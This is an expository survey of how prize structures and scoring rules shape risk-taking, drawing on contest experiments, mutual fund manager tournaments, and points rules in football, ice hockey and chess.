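Fang and colleagues tested the model in early 2023 with 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student built a distribution by placing 100 markers on scores from 0 to 50, with each marker representing a 1% chance of that score. The markers' scores could total at most 900, so the average could be at most 9. A cautious student could put every marker on 9. The computer then drew a score from each student's distribution, ranked the group and awarded the prizes. Students played 20 rounds, one of which counted for payment. Five versions of the contest each had four contestants and the same total prize money.

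| Prizes, lowest to highest | Standard deviation: predicted | Observed | Skewness: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 | −1.06 | −0.97 |

Students gambled more when the top prize was larger relative to the rest, although the differences between the second and third rows and between the last two were not statistically reliable. Under the two most unequal schemes, they took less risk than the model predicts. With one large prize, they also took more risk when there were four contestants instead of two, as the average standard deviation rose from 6.2 to 9.2.

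Another failed prediction was that tripling a two-person contest, to six contestants and three winners, would increase the standard deviation from 5.2 to 6.8. The observed figures were 6.2 in the two-person contest and 6.0 in the six-person contest, a difference that could easily be chance. Gambling did not lower these students' average score, so the experiment can't show how much of it they would have given up for a better chance at the top prize.

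### Penalising last place

Scott Gilpatric (2009) proposed controlling risk with three levels of pay: one for first place, one for last place and one for everybody in between. As Andersson and colleagues explain, the idea works because extra spread makes a contestant more likely to come last as well as first. Take three equal contestants and prizes W₁, W₂ and W₃. If one of them adds a little symmetric spread, her chances of coming first and last both rise by the same amount, q. Her expected prize changes by

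q(W₁ − W₂) − q(W₂ − W₃) = q(W₁ + W₃ − 2W₂).

In a winner-take-all contest, second and last place pay the same, so the second part of the sum disappears and spread brings a clear gain. The gain disappears if second place pays exactly halfway between first and last, and becomes a loss if second place pays more than that. Second place works like a draw between two equal sides, which also has a break-even value of one half.

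Unlike Hvide, Gilpatric assumes that spread has a cost. Either assumption can be realistic. Andersson and colleagues note that choosing a volatile stock instead of a steady one costs nothing, whereas developing an unusually original product design takes time and money. When spread is costly, contestants won't add it if they gain nothing from it. Gilpatric shows that, under certain assumptions, a designer can then use three levels of pay to obtain any combination of effort and spread.

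The penalty works best if it applies to last place alone. Fang and colleagues prove that penalising the lowest rank reduces risk-taking, but that extending the penalty to further ranks increases it again. Their formula gives these figures for four contestants:

| Prizes, lowest to highest | Who receives the penalty | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 4 | Nobody | 1.29μ² |
| 0, 2, 2, 4 | Last place | 0.27μ² |
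| 0, 0, 2, 4 | Bottom two | 0.68μ² |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | Everyone but the winner | 1.29μ² |

Penalising last place removes about four-fifths of the variance, but penalising everyone except the winner restores all of it, because a middle result again earns no more than the worst one.

Making prizes more equal can also increase risk-taking. Suppose the prizes are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the designer moves 0.75 from first place to last, which makes them 1.75, 2, 3 and 3.25. The variance of performance rises from 0.33μ² to 0.40μ². The last-place prize is now almost as large as the third-place prize, so contestants lose less by finishing last.

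When prizes are evenly spaced, contestants gain nothing from spreading their scores symmetrically, but those in Fang and colleagues' model still gamble. Their scores vary only if they choose to take risks. If all of them played safe, one could get slightly ahead of the rest by accepting a small chance of a very low score, as in the example with scores of 11 and 0. In Gilpatric's model, everyone's performance already varies somewhat, so a slight edge doesn't guarantee a win.

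### Four prize schemes in the laboratory

Andersson and colleagues tested the three-level idea in 2014 at the University of Copenhagen, with 237 participants in groups of three. They explained the contest as a competition between old cannons, where the longest shot wins. Moving the cannon forward represents effort and raises the average distance. Lengthening the barrel represents spread and makes both very long and very short shots more likely.

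Participants could buy up to 30 units of each, and x units cost x²/20 Danish crowns. The distance initially changed by a random amount from −50 to +50, with all values equally likely. Each unit of spread widened this range by one at both ends. Every group played five rounds under each of four schemes, all of which paid out 360 crowns in total.

| Scheme | First, second and third prize | Effort: predicted | Observed | Spread: predicted | Observed |
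|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Single loser | 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Small differences | 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Large differences | 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |

Gilpatric's argument explains the predicted spreads. If nobody has bought any spread, one unit raises a contestant's chances of coming first and last by about a third of a percentage point each. Under winner-take-all, this raises the expected prize by 1.20 crowns, and the first unit costs only 0.05. In the two schemes with evenly spaced prizes, the gain and the loss cancel out. In the single-loser scheme, the unit lowers the expected prize by 0.60 crowns.

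Participants reacted to the prizes in roughly the expected direction, but much less sharply. They bought significantly more spread under winner-take-all than under any other scheme. Their effort under winner-take-all was not significantly higher than under the single-loser scheme or the one with large differences, although the theory predicts a large gap.

Andersson and colleagues conclude that the single-loser scheme did best, because it combined fairly high effort with low spread and made group members behave more alike. Winner-take-all did worst overall. The single-loser scheme was also the participants' most common first choice, at 29% against 22% for winner-take-all, although that is weak evidence of a real preference.

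Some of the spread that participants bought under the other three schemes was probably a mistake. They bought somewhat less over the five rounds, and those who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning bought less than the others. Neither pattern appeared under winner-take-all, where buying spread makes sense. The participants who put in the most effort also tended to buy the most spread, so an organiser who excludes erratic contestants may lose some of the hardest workers.

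### When winner-take-all brings out the most effort

Winner-take-all looks better in the model in *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025). Each contestant chooses how much costly effort to make and can add any luck that averages zero, provided that output, the sum of effort and luck, never falls below zero. The prizes add up to 1, and last place gets nothing. Kim and colleagues prove that no other division of the prizes produces more effort on average than giving everything to the winner. The proof covers effort costs that curve upwards, curve downwards, or switch once from one to the other.

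Effort usually becomes harder as it increases, so that each unit costs more than the one before. In that case all contestants choose the same effort and then gamble around it, exactly as in Fang and colleagues' model. The expected prize again rises in a straight line with output. An average output of x earns the average prize, 1/n, so one more unit of output is worth 1/(nx). Contestants raise their effort until the next unit costs just that much, which means that

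x × c′(x) = 1/n,

where c′(x) is the cost of the next unit. The way the prizes are divided doesn't appear in this equation. For three contestants and a cost of x², effort is about 0.41 under every scheme. Winner-take-all therefore only ties for the highest effort, while its output has four times the variance of the scheme that pays everyone but the last. A designer who dislikes spread would have no reason to choose it.

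Winner-take-all prizes produce strictly more effort than more equal prizes when, over part of the relevant range, each additional unit of effort costs less than the one before. Unequal prizes push contestants towards very high or very low output. Under falling costs, working at full effort half the time costs less than working at half effort all the time. In the simplest such case, competition drives each contestant's average cost up to the average prize, so contestants exert more effort when each unit costs less.

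If contestants could not gamble, they would have to vary their output by varying their effort, and the result for rising costs would reverse, with winner-take-all producing the least effort of any scheme. Suppose effort x costs x² and a contestant wants an output of 0 or 2 with equal chance. If she alternates between efforts of 0 and 2, her average cost is 2. If she can gamble, she can always make an effort of 1, at a cost of 1, and take a gamble that adds or subtracts 1 with equal chance.

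Contestants can add risk without penalty in both this model and Hvide's, so that can't explain why the conclusions differ. Hvide restricts the kinds of distribution that contestants can choose, whereas Kim and colleagues allow any shape, including very skewed ones. They also require output to be at least zero, which limits how far a contestant can gamble. For example, someone whose average output is 1 can reach 10 at most one time in ten. More effort raises that average and so allows bigger gambles, whereas in the two-worker example, bigger gambles make effort less worthwhile. The research questions differ too. Hvide asks what happens to effort in a standard tournament once contestants can choose their risk, while Kim and colleagues ask which division of a fixed sum brings out the most effort.

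The cost of risk matters when comparing Kim and colleagues' result with Gilpatric's. If increasing spread is costly and makes effort harder, they expect winner-take-all to drop from a tie to last place, and the scheme that pays everyone except the last-place contestant to produce the most effort. If reducing spread is costly, as when a factory tries to eliminate errors, winner-take-all becomes strictly best. In the Copenhagen experiment, participants paid for spread, and winner-take-all showed no clear effort advantage. But this isn't a direct test of the model, because participants could only widen a symmetric range.

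### When a designer wants spread

In some contests, the organiser uses only the best entry. For the three contestants in Fang and colleagues' model, the formula for Q(p) also gives the expected best and worst performances:

| Who receives a prize | Expected best | Expected worst |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | 1.8μ | 0.3μ |
| First and second, evenly spaced | 1.5μ | 0.5μ |
| First and second equally | 1.35μ | 0.6μ |

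If everyone played safe, both figures would be μ. An organiser who keeps only the best design gains a lot from the gambling that a single prize encourages and loses nothing from the failures. High-variance play in the first contest isn't reckless, because it serves the organiser. An employer who depends on everyone's work would much prefer the last scheme.

Kim and colleagues cite the Rainhill Trials of 1829, in which the Liverpool and Manchester Railway sought the best locomotive design. One entry, *Cycloped*, was relatively predictable because a horse powered it. *Novelty* was a much riskier design that might have achieved unprecedented power. The winner was *Rocket*, a steam locomotive that combined several recent innovations. In an earlier draft, Kim and colleagues also cite a $50 million US government competition to develop RNA vaccines delivered by a skin patch. By contrast, a public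 agency that wants to sustain a broad range of research may prefer to spread its money over many projects.

In the cases discussed so far, gambling does not change average performance. Nutz and Zhang (2022) study a model in which it can lower the average in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*. Each contestant privately watches their own randomly moving score and decides when to stop, and a score that reaches zero stays there. If scores tend to fall over time, waiting for a lucky rise lowers a contestant's final score on average.

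Even then, paying only the winner gives the highest expected top score. A risk-averse designer who cares about the average contestant does better with more equal prizes, because contestants stop sooner and lose less to the drift. The best scheme for a middle rank is less obvious. With ten contestants and no drift, the fifth-placed contestant's expected score is highest when the top seven receive equal prizes.

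## Fund managers paid by rank

A mutual fund pools money from many investors, and a manager decides which shares to buy with it. Investors create an informal contest among managers when they pick funds from last year's rankings. Economists have studied this contest since the 1990s. Funds publish their returns, so anyone can estimate how much risk a manager took before and after learning how she ranked.

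### From rank to pay

Investors put most of their new money into the funds that performed best, but they are slower to withdraw money from funds that performed badly. The fund company charges a percentage of the money it manages, so inflows raise its income. The manager benefits too, because her pay usually depends on both her results and the size of her fund.

*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) finds that US stock funds in the top 5% of their category grew by nearly 12% from new money in the following year. A fund that manages $1 billion and charges 0.5% a year would earn about $600,000 more in annual fees from an inflow of that size, for as long as the money stayed.

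Economists call this kind of reward convex, meaning each step up the ranking is worth more near the top than near the bottom. Keith Brown and Laura Starks describe a typical bonus with a similar effect in *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*. A manager who finishes in the top quarter receives a full year's salary, one in the next quarter receives half that, and one below the median receives nothing.

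Suppose a manager is sure to beat 40% of her peers, which earns no bonus. If she takes a gamble that gives her an equal chance of beating 10% or 70% of them, her average rank stays the same, but her average bonus rises to a quarter of her salary. A manager who is sure to beat 80% already has the full bonus. If she took a gamble with an equal chance of beating 60% or all of her peers, her average bonus would fall to three-quarters of the full amount. As in the threshold model, a wider spread of results helps the manager who is behind and hurts the one who is ahead.

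Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated how inflows depended on performance for growth funds and growth-and-income funds from 1982 to 1992. They used the shape of that relationship to work out which funds would attract more money by raising risk and which by lowering it, given their returns so far that year. They then compared each fund's shareholdings in September and December, and found that funds had changed their risk in line with these incentives. The fund company's goal of having more money to manage differed from investors' goal of getting the best return for the risk they bore.

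### Do losing managers take more risk?

In the best-known test, *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), Brown, Harlow and Starks studied 334 growth-oriented funds and treated each calendar year as a separate contest. Brown and Starks give the period as 1980 to 1991, although the published abstract starts it in 1976. The researchers sorted funds into midyear winners and losers by whether their return so far that year was above or below the median. They then divided each fund's volatility (the standard deviation of its returns) after midyear by its volatility before midyear.

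Losers had high ratios more often than winners did. If managers ignored their rank, the two groups would be equally likely to have them. Brown and Starks report that the effect was much stronger in the last few years of the sample, and they connect this with the attention that the financial press had paid to fund rankings since the mid-1980s. The comparison is relative, so the result could come from losers raising their risk or from winners reducing theirs.

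*Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) repeated the test with daily returns, and the effect disappeared. Half a year has only six monthly returns, and a volatility estimate based on them is typically off by about 30%. With 125 daily returns, the typical error falls to about 6%.

Busse attributes the difference between the monthly and daily results to a bias in the monthly estimates, caused by correlation between one day's return and the next. If a good day tends to follow a good day, gains and losses build up over the month instead of cancelling out. A correlation of just 0.1 between successive days raises the volatility calculated from monthly returns by about 9%. A change in that correlation can therefore look like a change in risk even if the manager has changed nothing.

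Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found a different problem he calls sorting bias. Sorting funds by their first-half returns also tends to sort them by their first-half risk. Suppose every fund normally has 15% volatility, but by chance half have 18% for the first six months and half have 12%. In a rising market, the riskier funds will mostly be the winners. When all the funds return to 15%, the winners appear to have cut their risk and the losers to have raised it, although no manager has reacted to her rank. In a falling market, the riskier funds are mostly losers, and the false effect is reversed.

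*A note on sorting bias correction in regression-based mutual fund tournament tests* (Karoui and Meier, 2015) explains that Schwarz's criticism applies to both the winner-and-loser grid and the regressions other researchers had used. After correcting for the bias, Schwarz still found evidence that managers who were behind at midyear raised their risk.

### The fear of dismissal

The bonus example leaves out that a manager who gambles and fails may lose her job. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, argue that the fear of losing a job can outweigh the hope of a bonus, especially when share prices are falling. Fund companies then close more funds, dismiss more managers and start fewer new funds, so a manager who loses her job will struggle to find another. A high rank is also worth less, because few investors are putting in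 new money.

Kempf and colleagues examined 18,924 yearly records of US funds from 1980 to 2003. They calculated the risk managers intended to take in the second half of each year by combining each fund's holdings in that half with the volatility of those shares in the first half. This way, an unexpected rise in the shares' volatility didn't count as a manager's decision to take more risk.

Losing managers increased their intended risk more than winning managers did in years when the market had risen by midyear, but less in the seven years when it had fallen. In those seven years, the increases of the best- and worst-ranked managers differed by about a tenth of an average fund's risk. When the researchers pooled all the years, the two effects cancelled out and rank appeared not to matter.

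The reversal may also explain why Brown and colleagues' result varied over time. From 1980 to 1985, when winners and losers took similar risks, the market was down at midyear in two of the six years. It was not down at midyear in any year from 1986 to 1991, when losers took more risk than winners.

A smaller prize can't explain the reversal alone, because it would weaken the losers' reason to gamble without making them more cautious than the winners. Fear of dismissal would make them more cautious, but sorting bias would produce the same reversal between rising and falling markets. Measuring risk from holdings removes the part of the bias that comes from changes in the shares' own volatility, but a manager who drifts into risky shares and then returns to her usual mix would still distort the comparison.

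Kempf and colleagues found that managers who had taken more risk than they intended later reduced it, and the reversal remained when the researchers adjusted for this. That adjustment gives some protection against the bias, but it is not the correction Schwarz later proposed.

### Leaders who lock in their gains

Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers focused on the wrong managers. In their model, several equally skilled managers compete for a single prize over two periods, with a limit on how much risk each can take. All of them take the maximum risk in the first period. In the second, the trailing managers continue to do so, and only the leader might take less.

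A leader with one rival should always remove all her risk, but with more rivals she should do so only if her lead is large enough, because one of them may get lucky. Suppose two rivals are tied, and each can still gain or lose with a standard deviation of one point.

| Leader's advantage | Chance of winning with no risk | Chance of winning with the same risk as her rivals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 33% |
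| One point | 71% | 63% |

Chen and colleagues tested the model on daily returns from 1999 to 2022, with 58,419 yearly fund records in 12 categories. They compared each fund's volatility in the first and second halves of the year. Funds in the top fifth of their category at midyear cut their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points more than mid-ranked funds did. This difference is small compared with the average fund's volatility of 20%.

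Most of the reduction in volatility came from the funds furthest ahead. Those in the top 5% cut their volatility by about 1.9 points relative to mid-ranked funds, while those between the 80th and 90th percentiles barely changed. The cuts were larger when the researchers measured rank later in the year, which is consistent with managers protecting a lead when rivals have less time to catch up.

Contrary to the model's prediction, funds in the bottom fifth also cut their volatility, by 0.34 points relative to middling funds, and those furthest behind cut it most. Chen and colleagues suggest that the trailing managers may have feared dismissal. In the later months, the trailing funds' cuts were no longer distinguishable from zero.

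The cuts at both ends could reflect a return to normal risk, because funds that take unusual risks tend to finish near the top or the bottom. That would lower volatility in both groups, most of all at the extremes. Chen and colleagues reply that, once they remove the effects of market-wide risks, there is no obvious reason for risk-takers to be more common among leaders than among funds at the bottom. Yet the leaders' risk depended more strongly on their distance from the other funds. This difference is better evidence of deliberate choice than the size of either cut.

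The research supports a modest version of the original claim. Rank seems to affect how much risk managers take, and winners often become more cautious than losers. Economists still disagree about whether losing managers increase their risk, and the answer appears to depend on the period and on how economists measure risk. All these tests measure changes within a year. If competition leads every manager to take too much risk from January onwards, as Chen and colleagues' model predicts, comparing the year's two halves won't detect it.

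### When a top rank became less valuable

If convex rewards encourage losing managers to gamble, less convex rewards should discourage them from doing so. Kim (2019), in *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives*, found that inflows responded less strongly to high performance after 2000. Before 2000, low-ranked managers had increased their risk towards year-end, but they stopped doing so afterwards. Fang and colleagues note that this agrees with their contest model.

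Ma's *Flow-Performance Relationship and Tournament Behavior in the Mutual Fund Industry* likewise finds that whether funds trailing at midyear raise their risk depends heavily on how convex the relationship between performance and inflows is.

Other things also changed after 2000, including a long fall in share prices that would have made managers worry about their jobs. But Kim's finding also rests on other comparisons. Top funds attracted less money when funds in general were doing well or had similar results, and low-ranked managers took less additional risk at those times.

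Kim finds that top funds receive less new money when the average fund has also done well, perhaps because investors see less reason to prefer them. This is hard to reconcile with Kempf and colleagues' account, in which a good year for the market gives losing managers more reason to gamble. They assume that a rising market makes a top rank more valuable because more new money arrives. In both studies, however, losing managers take more risk when they believe a high rank will pay more.

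### Rankings without rank-based pay

Fund data can't separate a manager's wish for a bonus from her wish to beat her colleagues. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, separated the two motives in experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Some participants saw an anonymous ranking that had no effect on their pay. Professionals who were behind took more risk when they saw this ranking, while students who were behind did so only if their rank affected their pay.

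Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel's 2016 draft, an earlier version of the paper, describes the investment task with 204 professionals. In groups of six, each professional made eight decisions about how to divide their money between a safe asset that returned 1.5% per period and a risky one that returned 3.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9%. They could also borrow to put up to twice their money into the risky asset.

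Without a ranking, professionals put an average of 88% of their money into the risky asset. With an unpaid ranking, the figure rose to 104%. In a third version of the game, which paid only the top three in each group, the average was 111%, not significantly higher than with the unpaid ranking. Professionals in first place invested about 95% whether or not they saw a ranking. Those in the bottom half invested between 116% and 120% when they saw one, around 30 percentage points more than people at the same ranks who didn't.

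Taking more risk in this game also raised the average return, so a professional who reacted to the ranking wasn't necessarily investing badly. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2020) removed this complication in *Delegated investment decisions and rankings*, a study of 805 professionals, most of whom invested real clients' money. The professionals started each round with different amounts, spaced $4.50 apart. They could take a certain $2.25 or a gamble with a 75% chance of gaining $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. Both choices are worth $2.25 on average, so the gamble adds risk without raising the average return (a mean-preserving spread).

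The safe payment was too small to move anyone up the ranking, while a successful gamble moved a person up two places. A failed gamble could drop the leader four places, but the person in last place could fall no further. Professionals who were behind gambled more, as much with clients' money as with their own. Tentative evidence suggested that a flat fee weakened the effect.

*Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019) found that publicly announcing winners or losers had little influence on professionals' risk-taking, because those who were behind already took more risk for the sake of their self-image. A company that abolishes rank-based bonuses but keeps its league tables may therefore still see some of this risk-taking.

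### What the gambling costs investors

According to Fang and colleagues, Strack (2016) argues that rank competition between funds makes investors worse off. To overtake its rivals, a fund has to hold different assets, so managers add risk specific to their own fund. In Chen and colleagues' model, a trailing manager has another reason to do this, because the leader could copy a bet on the whole market and keep her lead. Fund-specific risk doesn't raise investors' average return, so it leaves risk-averse investors worse off.

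A standard approximation treats risk as equivalent to a yearly loss of half the investor's risk aversion times the variance of her return. Suppose a fund's own risk rises from 5% to 10% and the investor has a moderate risk aversion of 3. If all her money is in that fund, the extra risk is as bad for her as losing about 1.1% of her wealth each year. If she divides her money equally between ten such funds that make unrelated bets, the equivalent loss is only about 0.1%.

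Fang and colleagues note that convex rewards also make returns positively skewed, and some investors like such lottery-like returns. These investors also tend to hold few funds and so bear most of the cost, but they may get something they value in exchange.

### A price on bad results

A manager who can be dismissed faces three possible outcomes instead of two. In the invented example below, she earns a bonus if she beats the average fund by at least 5 percentage points and loses her job if she falls 10 points behind. Her final result follows a normal distribution, and she can double its standard deviation from 4 points to 8.

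| Expected result against the average fund | Change in chance of a bonus | Change in chance of dismissal | Doubling the spread pays if dismissal costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | +16 points | +10 points | 1.6 bonuses |
| 2 points behind | +15 points | +14 points | 1.1 bonuses |
| 6 points behind | +8 points | +15 points | 0.5 bonuses |
| 12 points behind | +2 points | −9 points | Any amount |

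If losing her job would cost her 1.3 bonuses, she gambles when level with the average fund but not when 2 or 6 points behind. This could explain why the trailing managers in Chen and colleagues' data became more cautious. *Do Portfolio Manager Contracts Contract Portfolio Management?* reaches a similar conclusion by treating the manager's contract as a financial option. Volatility is worth most to a manager whose return is close to her benchmark, and it probably matters less as her risk of being fired increases.

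In the last row, fear of losing her job does little to restrain a manager who already expects to lose it, and a gamble is her best chance of keeping it. Kempf and colleagues call this gambling for resurrection. They think it mainly tempts short-sighted managers, because a disastrous result could also stop a manager from finding another job.

A learning agent with a win-only reward is like a manager who loses nothing by being dismissed, so doubling the spread helps it in every row. Evidence that fund managers show restraint is therefore a poor reason to expect restraint from the agent. Many managers also face limits on risk, and all of them carry their reputations into the next year. An agent that starts each game afresh has no such reasons for caution unless its designer includes them in the reward or restricts what the agent can do.

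## How scoring rules change risk in sport

Sports leagues sometimes change the value of a draw while the teams and the rest of the rules stay almost the same. Football used to give two points for a win and one for a draw. English football raised a win to three points in 1981, which reduced the value of a draw from half a win to a third. Other leagues followed by the mid-1990s, after FIFA, the sport's world governing body, adopted the rule.

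FIFA wanted more attacking play, so it raised the reward for a win from two points to three and kept a draw at one. This reduced the share of forgone draws that a level team must turn into wins to break even on a gamble from a half to a third.

### Why three points need not mean more attack

The change affects a team differently depending on the score. This table shows how many points one more goal is worth near the end of a match.

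| Score | Gain from scoring, old rule | New rule | Cost of conceding, old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One goal ahead | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| One goal behind | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the reward for a soccer win from two points to three, with a draw still worth one, doubles what a tied team can gain from a goal. It also doubles what the team can lose by conceding an equalizer once it has scored, so it has a stronger reason to stop attacking and start defending.

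Brocas and Carrillo (2004), in *Do the “Three-Point Victory” and “Golden Goal” Rules Make Soccer More Exciting?*, use game theory to show that teams may have less reason to attack when a win earns three points instead of two. Under the three-point rule, both sides should attack more late in a level match. Early on, however, a weaker team should defend more, because falling behind is now worse and the team can still try to win near the end, when its opponent has little time to reply. Over the whole match, the extra defending can outweigh the extra attacking.

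This can still fit the threshold model, in which underdogs gain from a wider spread of results, because defending in football can itself be a way to rely on luck. Suppose a favourite averages two goals a match and an underdog one, and the underdog can halve both averages by slowing the game. If goals arrive at random and independently, the results are as follows.

| Style of match | Underdog wins | Draw | Underdog loses |
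|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 18% | 21% | 61% |
| Slow | 18% | 35% | 47% |

By slowing the match, the underdog wins almost as often and draws many games it would have lost. This is worth doing if a draw is worth more than about 1% of a win, so the underdog should still play slowly when a draw's value falls from a half to a third of a win. The favourite wins more often in an open match, and a win is now worth more relative to a draw. If the favourite attacks harder as a result, the underdog has even more reason to slow the game down.

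*Changing rewards in contests* finds that in the Portuguese league, teams much weaker than their opponents became more defensive after the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three. Favourites scored more goals than before and underdogs scored fewer.

### What happened on the pitch

The most detailed evidence comes from Spain, which adopted three points for a win in 1995. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared teams' league matches before and after the change. To control for general changes in playing style, they also looked at the same teams' matches in another competition, where the rewards hadn't changed.

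According to Palacios-Huerta's later summary, teams attacked more after the change, with more shots and corners. But they also committed more fouls and received more yellow cards, and the number of goals didn't change. Teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored less and allowed their opponents fewer attempts. The change reduced attendance, the opposite of what its supporters had hoped for.

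Red cards, which send a player off for the rest of the match, show a similar pattern. *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage* (del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons, 2010) compares sendings-off, grouped by the score at the time, in the last Spanish season under the old rule and the first under the new one. Teams that were ahead went from 0.07 sendings-off per match to 0.13, while teams that were behind went from 0.20 to 0.16. The counts are small, at roughly 27 and 60 for teams that were ahead, but the increase fits the table above. A lead had become more valuable, and teams were more willing to break the rules to protect it.

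The evidence is mixed on whether the three-point rule reduced draws. Moschini's *Incentives and Outcomes in a Strategic Setting* covers 35 countries over 30 years and finds more goals and fewer draws under the rule. In *Does the three-point rule make soccer more exciting?* (2016), Hon and Parinduri find neither more goals nor more decisive matches in Germany's top league, though they find some evidence that teams losing at half-time scored more in the second half.

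*Encouraging offensive play* (Csató and Winkelmann, 2025) reviews the disagreement over whether the rule reduced draws. A comparison of German league and cup matches found a clear fall in draws, but other researchers argue that the share of draws in the German league fluctuates too much to identify the rule's effect. The large international sample makes some average reduction in draws plausible, but it doesn't show that draws fell in every league or that matches became more attacking overall.

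*Why winning a soccer game is worth 5 points* (2023) tries to infer the right value of a draw from match results, but those results depend on the scoring rule in force. When a win earned two points, the results suggested that a draw should be worth almost nothing, and when it earned three, they suggested a fifth of a win. The paper therefore recommends changing the rule in small steps and checking how teams respond to each one.

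### The same points in a different tournament

League points matter mainly because they determine a team's final position, so a change of format can alter the value of a draw even if the points stay the same. The Champions League, Europe's main competition for football clubs, gave three points for a win both before and after its 2024 reform. Draws fell from an average of 23% of first-stage matches in the 21 seasons before the reform to 15% in the two seasons after it.

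Before the reform, the clubs played in groups of four, and the top two in each group reached the last 16. Now 36 clubs share one table, and only the top eight go through directly. Csató and Winkelmann simulated both formats. For each match, they used a draw as the baseline and divided the amount a win would add to a team's chance of qualifying by the amount a defeat would subtract. If a draw is worth a fraction b of a win, this ratio is (1 − b)/b. A ratio of 1 means that a draw is worth half a win, and a ratio of 2 means that it is worth a third of a win.

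Under the old format, the ratio for reaching the last 16 directly was below 1 for the top-seeded teams in almost all matches, so a draw was in effect worth more than half a win to them, despite the three-point rule. In the new format, the ratio is between 1.76 and 2.02, so a draw is worth 0.33 to 0.36 of a win. About half of the overall increase in the incentive to attack comes from the change in how many teams qualify, and the rest from replacing the groups with a single table.

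The simulation shows that teams have more reason to attack, but it can't prove that this caused the fall in draws. Two seasons are also too few for a reliable test.

### Ice hockey's point for losing

The National Hockey League (NHL) in North America also wanted fewer draws, but its rule change made teams more cautious for much of the game. Before the 1999–2000 season, a game tied after 60 minutes went to five minutes of overtime, in which the first goal won. The winner got two points and the loser none. If nobody scored, each team got one. From that season on, the overtime loser also got one point.

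Under the new rule, each team starts overtime with one point and only a win brings another, so the overtime reward is win-only. Banerjee, Swinnen and Weersink (2004), in *Skating on Thin Ice*, model two equal teams that can either attack or defend. Suppose a team attacking a defensive opponent is more likely to concede than to score. Under the old rule, which gave the overtime loser no points, both teams should defend. Under the new rule, a team that concedes gets the same one point as it would for a draw, so both should attack.

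Jason Abrevaya, an economist then at Purdue University, studied 7,821 games from before and after the change. Purdue News' *Purdue prof says hockey rule changes miss the goal* (2002) gives these figures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overtime games that ended level | 71.1% | 55.5% |
| Shots on goal per overtime | 3.97 | 5.46 |
| Games that reached overtime | 19.8% | 22.2% |

The points rule may not be the only reason overtime became more exciting, because the league also reduced each team from five skaters to four in overtime, which left more room to attack. The increase in games reaching overtime is better evidence that teams responded to the points, because they still had five skaters during the first 60 minutes. *Fit to be Tied* (Abrevaya, 2004) describes this increase as predictable from the incentives, though the league hadn't intended it.

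Overtime now creates an extra point. The two teams share two points if a game is decided in normal time and three if it is decided in overtime. If 55.5% of overtime games end level, two equal teams can each expect about 1.22 points from reaching overtime, compared with 1 under the old rule. Since 2005, a shootout has settled any game still level after overtime, so the average is now 1.5 points, or three-quarters of the value of a win.

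Near the end of a level game, scoring gains a team half a point on average, and conceding loses it one and a half. Attacking raises a team's expected points only if it is more than three times as likely to score as to concede. Players know this. Matt Niskanen, a defenceman in his thirteenth NHL season, told Sielski (2020), in *If the Flyers make the playoffs*, that at some point in the final period "your mindset switches". He said the switch had no fixed minute and might differ from team to team.

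Teams also seem to respond to who receives the other point. The league has an Eastern and a Western conference, and teams compete for playoff places mainly within their own. Giving a point to a team from the other conference therefore does little harm to a team's playoff chances. *Inefficiencies in the National Hockey League Points System* (Lopez, 2015) found that several teams played a significantly higher share of overtime games against opponents from the other conference. Overtime was also more common in the months before the playoffs. Sports Illustrated's *The Case for Three-Point Wins* (2013) reports that, among games decided by two goals or fewer, those in April were 47.8% more likely to reach overtime than those in October.

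Longley and Sankaran (2007), in *The Incentive Effects of Overtime Rules in Professional Hockey*, dispute Abrevaya's prediction that all teams benefit from defending when a game is level late in normal time. A much stronger team, for example, may give up more by waiting for overtime than the extra point is worth.

One possible remedy is to give three points for a win in normal time and keep the two-to-one split in overtime. Every game would then produce three points, and reaching overtime would be worth exactly half a win to equally matched teams. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that a bigger reward for winning in normal time wouldn't stop teams from defending. Even when reaching overtime is worth half a win, a team should defend if attacking would lead it to concede more goals than it scores.

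### Chess and the easy draw

Elite chess players draw so often that organisers have tried several ways of making draws less attractive. The simplest is football's rule of three points for a win and one for a draw, which the Bilbao Masters tournament in Spain adopted in 2008. Under this rule, two players who draw both of their games against each other get two points each, but if each wins one, they get three each. Two friends could therefore gain by agreeing to exchange wins, which would gain them nothing under ordinary chess scoring.

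Norway Chess, another elite tournament, has awarded three points for a win and followed each drawn game with a short Armageddon game, in which a draw counts as a win for Black. The winner of the short game gets 1.5 points in total and the loser gets 1. If both players are equally likely to win the short game, drawing the main game is worth an average of 1.25 points, or about 0.42 of a win. Players therefore have less reason to avoid a draw than under football's rule.

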